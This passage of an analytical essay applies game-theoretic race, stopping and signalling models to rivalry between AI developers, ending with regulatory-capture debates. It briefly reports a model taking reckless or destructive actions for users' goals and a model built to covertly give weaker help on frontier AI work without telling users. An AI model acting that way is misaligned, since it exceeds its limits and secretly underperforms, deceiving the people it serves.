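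Correlation matters because a head start is valuable only if the rival's system is also safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, a firm with a safe one gets the whole market even if it arrives late. In this example, both systems are safe 20 percent of the time when their safety is unrelated and 45 percent of the time when it is identical. Going first is therefore worth about 8 in the first case and 18 in the second, compared with the first-period loss of 10. Once the correlation passes about 0.19, deploying early is the better choice whatever the rival does.

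### Waiting for a rival to go first

Correlation can also have the opposite effect and encourage a developer to wait. If A's and B's systems are equally safe or unsafe, A can learn exactly how safe its own system is by watching what happens when B launches, while B takes the risk. Waiting is most attractive when A's own test is poor and going first brings only a small advantage.

Suppose the systems' safety is identical, the risk is 60 percent, the test catches three-quarters of unsafe systems and the first firm keeps only 60 percent of the market. If both firms deploy early, each expects 10. If only one does, it expects 4 and its rival expects 16. If both wait, each expects about 7. So both wait, although each would earn more if both deployed early.

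Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but entry is too low only for maximizing the firms' profits. In the same example, waiting lowers the chance of a disaster from 60 percent to about 26 percent, because an unsafe system reaches the market only if at least one firm's test misses the fault. When the harm to society is very large and the two periods matter equally, society does best if neither firm deploys early.

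B's launch can tempt A to follow or to wait, depending partly on whether A's own test is more informative than B's experience. If it is, A has little to learn by watching, and B's launch makes A more eager to deploy. With a 55 percent risk and a correlation of 0.5, the test must catch more than about 65 percent of unsafe systems for a clean result to outweigh the news that B's system failed. As the risk rises, the model's outcome changes from a race to excessive waiting, and finally to neither firm deploying early.

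### What changes when the methods differ

Choi and colleagues assume that the firms are alike and agree about the risk, so applying their model to a safety dispute requires inference. Most directly, the model implies that real differences between methods should weaken the commercial reason to race, because a firm that expects its rival to fail has less need of a head start.

In the first example, with its 55 percent risk and perfect test, A should wait if it is certain that B's system is unsafe. If A waits, its expected payoff is 45 whatever B does, because B will either fail in public or withhold its system after testing. If A deploys early, its expected payoff is 35 if B waits and 40 if B also deploys early. If A instead thought its own system had only a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, it would deploy at once, but only because it expected an immediate profit.

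This argument holds only if B's failure would not hurt A. In the model, a disaster harms the public and the firm that caused it, while the rival gains customers. If a disaster would ruin A as well, and A's launch could stop or delay B's, the saviour premium applies again and A has a reason to hurry. A's low opinion of B's method can therefore lead A to wait or to hurry, depending on whether A expects to survive B's failure.

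Developers may also learn too little from each other's failures if they exaggerate how different their methods are. Suppose A's and B's methods each have a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the two being unsafe is 0.5. If B's system fails, A should raise its estimate for its own system from 10 to 55 percent. But if A believes the methods have nothing in common, it will leave the estimate at 10 percent and blame the failure on B's approach.

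Competition may make methods more alike. Dung and Mai expect private laboratories to avoid techniques that reduce performance, because they fear falling behind. That would push companies towards techniques that preserve performance but share weaknesses. In Choi and colleagues' model, similar systems strengthen the incentive to race. Neither paper tests this feedback loop, but it follows fairly naturally from the two together.

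Choi and colleagues recommend policies that encourage a wider range of approaches, such as giving academic researchers more computing power. That advice could increase the danger if a single failure would be fatal. In their model with the 55 percent risk, the chance that at least one system is unsafe when both firms deploy early is 80 percent with unrelated methods and 55 percent with identical ones. Firms with identical methods always deploy early in that example, so unrelated methods reduce the overall danger only if they make the firms wait at least 31 percent of the time.

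Developers can study more methods without deploying more of them. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternatives in reserve. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, for instance, developers could switch to a training approach designed to avoid it. A company in a race has little reason to pay for a method it may never sell, and Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed to develop the more expensive methods.

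## Doubt about whether a rival would stop

Two developers that would both rather stop can keep racing because neither is sure the other would stop too. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all said publicly that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that, in theory, their companies could have slowed their own models at any time. The leaders' proposals, however, depended on rivals cooperating. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to the US government, wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

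In static race models, each firm chooses once, so no firm reacts to news that a rival has stopped, or to the absence of such news. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study those reactions in two papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, while in the sequel, firms can slow down and speed up again.

### When each firm can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is irreversible because a firm may find it too expensive to rebuild the teams and infrastructure it has let go. A firm that stops can keep selling what it has, but it loses business if its rival continues, and the danger lasts until both have stopped.

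Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. A firm weighs the rate at which further progress would raise its profits against the hazard rate. The race can go no further than the point where the hazard rate reaches the rate of profit growth a firm would get by pulling ahead of an equally advanced rival that had stopped. At that point, a firm would stop as soon as its rival did. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will stop immediately, so neither goes any further.

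The upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples (taking the model's unit of time as a year), progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 a year by enlarging the market and 0.5 a year by winning the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. Both firms stop when it reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years, but by then there is a 78 percent chance that a disaster has already happened. A firm with no serious rival would stop after about 1.9 years, when the chance is 44 percent.

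Even this limit depends on the hazard ending when development stops. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at the level the technology has reached. In that case, stopping only keeps the hazard from rising further, which is worth much less. With the numbers above, the upper limit disappears.

### When the news arrives late

A firm that stops first makes no progress on its own technology and loses customers to its rival until the rival finds out. The hazard also continues during that time. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a random detection lag.

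Their main numerical example starts when both firms would like to stop together. The hazard rate for disaster is 1 a year, which leaves a 37 percent chance of getting through each year without one. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and firms discount future profits at 0.1. If both stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit, compared with about 1.2 years if both race until disaster strikes. A firm that stops while its rival races on forever gets about 0.7 years.

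Slow news can in theory sustain an endless race between firms that each know the other is willing to stop, but with these numbers the average lag would have to be at least 15 years. With a shorter lag, racing for ever is not an equilibrium, because a firm gains by stopping first even against a rival that will race until it hears the news.

Shorter lags cause a milder problem. Each firm would like the other to stop first, so they play a war of attrition, in which both lose by holding out but hope the other gives in. If the average lag is about five weeks, stopping first is worth 8.9 and stopping second 9.5, because the second firm gains by racing on until it learns that the first has stopped. But if both hold out for another month, each loses about 0.6, as much as it could gain by stopping second, so neither can sensibly hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast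 enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

### A rival that may never stop

Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either a rational type, with the payoffs above, or a "crazy type" that never stops. Neither firm knows which type its rival is. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being the type that would stop.

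Firms in this position have two ways to stop. They can both stop on an agreed date, each without waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it finds out. Stopping first usually takes more trust, because even a willing rival keeps racing until it learns that the first firm has stopped.

The amounts of trust required divide the outcomes into three zones. The paper gives the boundaries as odds. Converted into probabilities, with the payoffs above and an average lag of two years, they are:

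| Trust | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| Above about 17% | Racing for ever is no longer certain in any equilibrium, and stopping together remains possible |

In the middle zone, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so publicly proposing a common stopping date could move both from racing to stopping. The same proposal would achieve nothing in the lowest zone, because each firm would do better to ignore it. In the highest zone, a firm that expected its rival to keep racing indefinitely would rather stop first.

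These boundaries are low because racing in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth a lot. With a hazard of 0.1 a year, a gain of 0.08 from a firm's own progress, a loss of 0.04 from its rival's and a discount rate of 0.05, the middle zone disappears. Firms then race forever in every equilibrium if trust is below about 36 percent.

High trust also can't protect against a rival that really won't stop. If each firm has a 50 percent chance of being willing to stop, two willing firms race for ever at most 4 percent of the time in the two-year example. But there is a 75 percent chance that at least one firm is unwilling, which makes disaster certain in the model. Trust solves the coordination problem between two willing firms, which matters most when each has underestimated the other's willingness.

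### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped makes stopping first less risky, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes breaking an agreement to stop together less dangerous. A firm can keep racing past the agreed date, wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped, and only then stop itself. Faster detection shortens that wait, so the firm spends less time exposed to the hazard.

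The table applies the model's formulas to two firms that are both willing to stop, but each believes there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing. Payoffs are in years of current profit.

| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for confirmation | Stop first | Both race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
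| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of two and a half years, keeping to the agreed date is slightly better than waiting for confirmation, so the agreement can hold. With a lag of one year, waiting is better and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race until disaster, even though they can monitor each other better than before. With a lag of six months, stopping first becomes better than an endless race.

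That last improvement is fragile. With trust this low and a six-month lag, the paper's guarantee still allows two willing firms to race forever up to about 90 percent of the time. If trust is below about 5 percent, even instant detection doesn't help, because the chance that anyone would respond to a stop is too small.

A monitoring system could do harm if it let each firm confirm somewhat faster that the other had stopped, without making either more willing to stop first. The harm occurs only when trust is fairly low, and nobody knows how much real developers trust each other. This risk is a reason to pair monitoring with something that raises trust or punishes the firm that waits.

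### Slowing down with the option to restart

AI companies can slow down without dissolving their research teams. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from zero to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed between zero and 1. There is no risk of catastrophe while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a catastrophe could end both firms' profits.

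In this model, pacing means moving along the threshold at the speed of safety progress, and racing means moving at full speed. The firms want only profit, so they count a disaster only as lost future profits.

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* the discount rate. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the payoffs relative to current profit are:

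joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If the safety speed is 0.5, a firm's gain from its own capability is 0.5 and its loss from the rival's progress is 0.3, then profits grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year when both firms race. When both pace, profits grow half as fast, at 0.1. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to growth, so pacing is at least as good if the hazard is at least 0.1. With a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit. Racing is worth about 6.7 years if the hazard is 0.05, 5 if it is 0.1, and about 3.3 if it is 0.2.

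Below 0.1, no agreement to pace forever can hold. Each firm does better if both race than if both pace, and a firm that races does at least that well whatever its rival does.

Between 0.1 and 0.25, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. A rival that always races will catch up, pass the threshold and bring the danger back. The middle zone of trust has the same kind of trap, though here neither firm doubts the other's rationality.

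Racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds the upper boundary, (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in this example. The leading firm can keep both firms safe for a while by holding its position on the threshold until the other catches up. It then gives up half of the growth it gets from its own progress, or 0.25 a year, while the rival's progress hurts it equally either way. If the hazard is greater than that, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't.

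A hazard of 0.1 means nearly a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and firms that care only about profit would race at any lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would pace at lower hazards. If safety progresses at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two boundaries fall to 0.04 and 0.1, because firms give up less growth by matching its pace.

Timing also matters, because existing systems in this model stay dangerous until safety catches up with them. With a hazard of 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, two level firms that have drifted above the threshold will pause if safety would catch up within about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because a pause would leave them exposed to the hazard for too long without growth. Firms that would have agreed to pace at the start may therefore refuse later.

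The option to restart helps hold an agreement together. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped cannot punish a rival that carries on. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms can pace on the understanding that any departure will start a permanent race. That threat is credible in the middle region, because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races. If its rival notices at once, a firm that breaks the agreement can expect no more than the racing payoff.

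Two firms can also cooperate in ways that are bad for everyone else. If the hazard is 0.15 in this example, an equilibrium exists in which both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms take turns at risky development, and each accepts the danger during the other's turn in return for its own turn. So even a stable understanding between developers doesn't necessarily keep them below the threshold.

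### Hidden internal models

Rivals usually see a company's models when it releases them, and its internal models may be well ahead of the released ones. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after this lag.

Suppose the lag is one year and A secretly starts racing while B keeps to a speed of 0.5. By the time B sees any sign of this, A is half a unit ahead. B can then race too, but can never close the gap, because A is already moving at full speed. For as long as the race lasts, A's profits will be about 16 percent higher than if the two firms had been level. The threat of a race still deters A, but less than it would if B could respond immediately.

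The table gives the longest lag at which joint pacing can survive with the same numbers as before.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | none |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | any |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. At a hazard of 0.12, an agreement is possible if developers release models four months after building them, but not if they wait a year.

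In this model, faster detection never makes cooperation harder, because a firm that is already pacing has less to gain from sprinting if it knows its rival would quickly find out. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can make cooperation harder, because a firm that expects to hear quickly that its rival has stopped can be tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself. Monitoring may therefore be more useful for maintaining a slowdown than for starting one.

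Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as the nonprofit METR work inside the company. Amodei's second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also includes embedded evaluators with employee-like access among its principles for legislation.

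The model leaves out any harm that a system does before release. If an unreleased system can cause a catastrophe, A's sprint endangers B before B can respond. A secret sprint is then more dangerous for B than in the model, but also less attractive to A, which would bear the same risk before earning any extra profit.

### When the rival sincerely believes it is safe

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, like *Racing to Ruin*, leaves out disagreement about methods, so applying either paper to a safety dispute takes some care.

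A developer that is convinced of its own method can look like the type that never stops. Suppose B thinks the hazard from A's system is 1 a year, as in the main example of *Racing to Ruin*, and A thinks it is 0.1. A's progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, so by its own estimate it should carry on even after B has stopped. To B, A then seems to be ignoring an obvious danger, even though A believes it is sensibly weighing a small risk against a large gain.

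But A may be racing mainly because of the saviour premium, in which case it might gladly stop if it could confirm that B had stopped for good. B can't easily tell these two versions of A apart, because both defend their method in public and keep building. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to stop unilaterally fits either version.

The crazy type in the model also never changes its mind, whereas a sincere developer might. Better evidence about A's method could make A willing to stop, and B should allow for that when deciding how much to trust A. If B dismisses A as irrational, it could give up on an agreement that was still possible.

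Extending these models to such a dispute would require a separate hazard for each developer's technology, and each developer's own estimate of both. Stopping first then becomes harder, because it leaves the rival with the supposedly more dangerous system developing alone. As a rough illustration, suppose that in the earlier example with a two-year lag, B thinks the hazard would double from 1 to 2 a year if A were developing alone. If everything else stays the same, B needs about 45 percent trust to stop first, up from 17 percent. If A thinks the same about B, A needs the extra trust too.

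The extension would also have to cover what each developer believes about the other's beliefs. Developer A might be willing to stop but expect developer B to mistake its confidence for stubbornness. A would then expect B to keep racing, and so would keep racing itself. Telling B that it is willing to stop may not help, since a developer that intended to continue would also want B to believe this.

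In a safety dispute, developers would also have to learn from experience, because a year without a disaster is evidence about the hazard. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms learn nothing from such a year because they already know the hazard. Suppose A starts out thinking its method is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a hazard of 0.2 a year. After three years without a disaster, A should lower its probability that the method is hazardous to about 35 percent. If the hazard really is 0.2, luck will have made A more confident and less willing to stop. If the danger appears only in much more capable systems, those three years provide little evidence about it, and A and B may disagree about that as well.

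The pacing model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has one safety threshold that both firms can see. In a safety dispute, A may think that its method has moved its own threshold far ahead, while B thinks that A passed the threshold months ago. If they have agreed to race after any departure from pacing, B could start racing in response to conduct that A sincerely considered safe. An agreement that works in the model could therefore fail between honest developers unless they first agree on how to measure the threshold.

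## What a developer's warning about a rival can tell others

A developer's warning about a rival is as hard to take at face value as its own promise to stop. The developer knows far more than regulators or the public about how AI systems fail, but it also gains if they restrict or avoid the rival's product. How much they can learn from the warning depends mainly on whether they can check its claims.

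### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled the hardest case, in which an expert knows something that a listener doesn't and sends a message at no expense and without proof. The listener, who knows the expert's bias, then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose developer B is the expert and a regulator is the listener. The question is how dangerous A's method is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants an accurate estimate. B wants the estimate to be 0.1 above the truth, so if the danger is 0.5, B wants the regulator to think it is 0.6. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the regulator's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

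Exact figures from B are useless to the regulator, because B would add 0.1 to its number if the regulator believed it. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 to compensate, B would add 0.2, and so on.

Vague messages work better. Suppose B says only "low" or "high", and the regulator takes "low" to mean anything below 0.3. The regulator then estimates the danger as the middle of each range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, B wants the regulator to estimate 0.4. Both estimates are equally far from 0.4, so B doesn't care which message it sends. B prefers "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

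For a bias of *b*, the boundary between the two messages is 0.5 − 2*b*. The boundary reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that level or above, B would say "high" whatever it knew. A third message can carry information only if the bias is below about 0.083. The table shows the most informative outcome at each level of bias, with the regulator's typical (root-mean-square) error.

| B's bias | Most messages that carry information | Boundaries | Regulator's typical error |
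|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | none | none | 0.29 |

In this model, the regulator allows for B's bias, so its estimates are right on average. But it gets less detailed information, which hurts B too, since B also wants the estimate to follow the truth. Crawford and Sobel show that before the expert learns the facts, both sides prefer the outcome with the most distinct messages. An honest developer therefore has a selfish reason to make its claims checkable.

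With a bias of 0.1, "low" covers less than a third of the scale and "high" covers the rest, so a rival's reassurance is more informative than its warning. A developer describing its own product usually has the opposite bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but also that it behaves better than other developers' models. Without checking either statement, a reader has more reason to believe the admission than the comparison. But the direction of the bias isn't always obvious, because a company that sells powerful models may gain from calling them dangerous.

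There is also always an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything B says, so B has no reason to choose its words carefully. A public that treats every safety warning as marketing could be stuck in this equilibrium, even if the companies' bias is small enough that their warnings could tell people something.

Real companies that make false statements can damage their reputations or be sued by investors. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses an expert who faces such penalties. The expert still exaggerates, and the listener discounts what it hears. The expert also sends the same most extreme message for many different degrees of danger, so others may learn little about the strength of a rival's evidence from its very strong language.

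### Evidence that a developer can only withhold

A developer can withhold verifiable evidence, such as authenticated test logs, but cannot fake it without being found out, so a regulator can learn something from the developer's silence. Suppose A has a verifiable safety score, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the regulator knows that A has it. If the regulator assumed that a silent A had an average score of 0.5, A would publish any higher score. A's score would then average 0.25 when A stayed silent, so A would publish any score above 0.25 too, and so on until A had a reason to stay silent only if its score was the very lowest.

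This pressure weakens if A might not have run the test. If the regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A has a score, A does best to hide any score below about 0.41. If the regulator thinks the chance is 90 percent, A does best to hide only scores below 0.24. A rule that required every developer to run the test would therefore increase the pressure to publish the result, even if publication stayed voluntary.

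In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that a sophisticated decision-maker, who knows what information exists and what each party wants, may not need competition between informed parties. Competition isn't generally enough for a less capable decision-maker. It can be if the parties' interests are so opposed that, for every mistake the decision-maker might make, someone who can prove the truth would gain by correcting it.

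Two AI developers meet that condition only partly. Suppose each knows whether both methods are safe and can prove it. If the regulator wrongly believes that A's method is unsafe, A will prove that it is safe. If A's method is safe and the regulator wrongly believes that B's is too, A will expose B. But if the regulator believes both methods are safe and neither is, exposing B would invite B to expose A, and the regulator may then stop them both. They may do better by keeping quiet, which leaves the most dangerous mistake uncorrected.

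Adding more critics doesn't make the evidence less selective if they all want the same outcome. Five competitors that would each gain from a restriction on developer A will tend to produce the same evidence and leave out the same evidence. Proof that A's method is unsafe should also make people more suspicious of the competitors' methods, so each competitor gains most from finding faults that its own method couldn't share and has a reason not to look too hard for others.

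A rival has a motive to expose faults in a developer's training, but the developer keeps the training records secret. Suleyman had to build his case against Anthropic largely from its published constitution, its public conduct and incidents involving other companies.

Nobody yet has evidence of how future models will behave, so others can learn nothing from a developer's silence on that question. Both sides can only offer forecasts, which again nobody can check.

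### Why paid advocates might find more

Someone also has to find the evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator, at least when the person paying them can't see how hard they work and can reward them only according to the final decision.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to tighten or loosen the rules on A's method. One inquiry looks for evidence of danger and another for evidence of safety. Each costs 1 and independently has a 40 percent chance of finding something. The rules change only if exactly one inquiry finds evidence, because evidence on both sides cancels out.

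A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the rules change has a 40 percent chance of earning it after one inquiry and a 48 percent chance after two. The second inquiry adds only 8 percentage points because it may cancel the result of the first. The bonus must be at least 12.5 to make the second inquiry worthwhile, so the regulator pays 6 on average for work that costs 2. If each inquiry succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would make a second one worthwhile.

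Now suppose the regulator hires an advocate for each side and pays a bonus to whichever one wins. Each wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough. On average, the regulator pays the two advocates a total of 2, which just covers their costs.

This is a good argument for giving critics a formal role, but it doesn't show that a neutral arbiter would do badly. A regulator that can supervise its investigators, or hire people who care about the answer, doesn't face the same problem. Advocates can also bury evidence that hurts their side, which does less harm if the opponent can find it too. Courts make this possible by letting each party demand documents from the other, but AI developers have no comparable right to see each other's training records outside a lawsuit.

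Developer B will pay for research showing that A's method is worse than its own, but not for research showing that both methods will fail. Someone other than a competing developer would have to fund the second kind of research and be able to get the evidence for it.

### Edison's side and alternating current

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison's company sold low-voltage direct current. Its rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current. Transformers could raise the voltage of alternating current to send it cheaply over long distances, then lower it for use in homes. In February 1888 Edison's company published a pamphlet warning that alternating current was deadly. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, campaigned to limit it to 300 volts, which would have removed much of its commercial advantage.

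That July, at Columbia College in New York, Brown shocked a dog with direct current at up to 1,000 volts. The dog survived, and he then killed it with alternating current at 330 volts. Nobody could accuse him of faking the result, but the earlier shocks had already weakened the dog. Brown claimed to be independent until 1889, when a New York newspaper published letters showing that he had cooperated with Edison's side.

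Alternating current was a real hazard. At the frequencies power companies use, it is more likely to stop a person's heart than the same amount of direct current. In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in a tangle of wires above a Manhattan street while a crowd watched.

Edison's side misled people about what to do. It presented the choice as one between alternating and direct current, but compared high-voltage alternating current with low-voltage direct current. Much of the danger came from the voltage and from badly insulated overhead wires. High-voltage direct current, which some street lighting used, could also kill. Better insulation, underground cables and transformers near the customer made alternating current safe enough to use. Edison's company became part of General Electric in 1892, and alternating current became the standard.

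A regulator who dismissed the warning because of who was behind it would have ignored a lethal hazard. But accepting the proposed remedy would have meant giving up cheap long-distance power. A rival's product can be dangerous without the critic's product being the right alternative. Suleyman could be right that Anthropic's training makes Claude harder to control even if Microsoft's draft code turns out to be no safer.

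### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up protecting established companies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers can't enter the market.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' article on the proposals, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in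 its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

The Associated Press interviewed experts, analysts and former government evaluators in September, after Amodei and Altman had both called for regulation. They thought Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, accused the companies of building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason" (in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026)).

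Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Amodei had already rejected the idea that AI has a marketing problem. In his June essay he argues that people are worried because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them.

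Anthropic's record is a good answer to the narrow charge that it invented its warnings to help sell shares, but not to the broader charge that it wants favourable rules, since a company can want those for years. The lobbying figures don't settle the matter either, because a company would spend money on lobbying whether it was frightened or wanted protection from competitors. 정 (2026), in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* on the Korean news site iNews24, cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice as much as a year earlier.

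It also proves little that a rule would favour large companies, because almost any fixed cost does. A mandatory test that costs $20 million takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $200 million. The test could still be worth the money. It is more useful to ask whether a rule that was easier on small companies would be equally safe. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt most of them, but not a small company that trains a very large model and lets anyone download it. The Washington Examiner article treats restrictions on such open models as central to his plan. The safety and commercial arguments for these restrictions are the hardest to separate, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

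Opponents of common rules have interests too. Meta is expanding an open ecosystem that strict advance approval could hurt, and Nvidia sells more chips when development goes faster. This is useful in one respect, because both companies have the motive and the money to expose a rule that only keeps out competitors. But none of these companies gains much by showing that a proposed rule is too weak. That criticism has come from outsiders such as the writer Dave Karpf. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison between independent monitoring of Anthropic and banking supervision, because banking regulators can rely on serious government penalties.

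### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has used a warning about other developers to justify restricting what they could do with its product. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic soon replaced this disclosure, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. The limits would "not be visible to the user" and might work by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal processing or adjusting some of its weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

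The system card still contains Anthropic's reasoning. The company worries about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that are as risky as its own but may have weaker safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this danger is. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argues that without enforcement it would be helping the developers most willing to break the ban. The system card also calls the limits "competitive use safeguards".

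The policy drew immediate criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

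Anthropic kept the restriction, but within two days it had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible. It now blocks such requests or passes them to an older model, and tells the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, describes keeping the restriction as legitimate and suggests that Anthropic probably had both competitive and safety motives.

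The visible version fits either motive, since a company worried about careless rivals would refuse to help them, and so would one that only wanted to stay ahead. Howard's objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic says it is concerned about the overall pace of AI development, and its research adds to that pace. Anthropic's best defence is that its progress is safer than other people's, which is the saviour premium again. The hidden version also made checking harder, because a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Claude had failed or held back.

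### What an interested warning is worth

A developer's interest in criticizing a rival is a reason to give its warning less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that developer A's method is unsafe. If its rival B would issue a warning 90 percent of the time when the method is unsafe and 60 percent of the time when it is safe, the warning should raise the regulator's estimate to about 39 percent. If B would issue the warning whether or not the method is safe, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. The estimate should fall only if B is more likely to attack a safe method than an unsafe one.

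Any evidence that B supplies with its warning is equally strong whoever presents it. A motivated critic also has a strong incentive to present its best evidence. If a well-funded rival has searched hard and still offers only weak evidence, stronger evidence may not exist, or may be available only inside the company it is criticising.

A developer can make its warning more credible by giving up profit, but only if an insincere developer wouldn't give up the same amount. Suppose a delay would lose either kind of developer 60 in profit. A sincere developer values the extra safety at 20, so its net loss is only 40, while an insincere one loses the full 60. If a reputation for caution is worth 50, only the sincere developer will delay. If it is worth 70, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares, both will delay, and outsiders won't be able to tell from the delay whether a developer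 is sincere.

The saviour premium can reverse this signal. Suppose the sincere developer thinks a delay would let a more dangerous rival get ahead, and counts that as a loss of 30 instead of a gain of 20. Its total loss from delaying is then 90. With a reputation worth 70, only the cynical developer delays.

This weakens Karpf's argument that Amodei is very concerned about the danger but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Someone who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in front could be terrified and still want the money from an IPO. Karpf has a better argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. This argument is better because good rules have to work even when executives are insincere.

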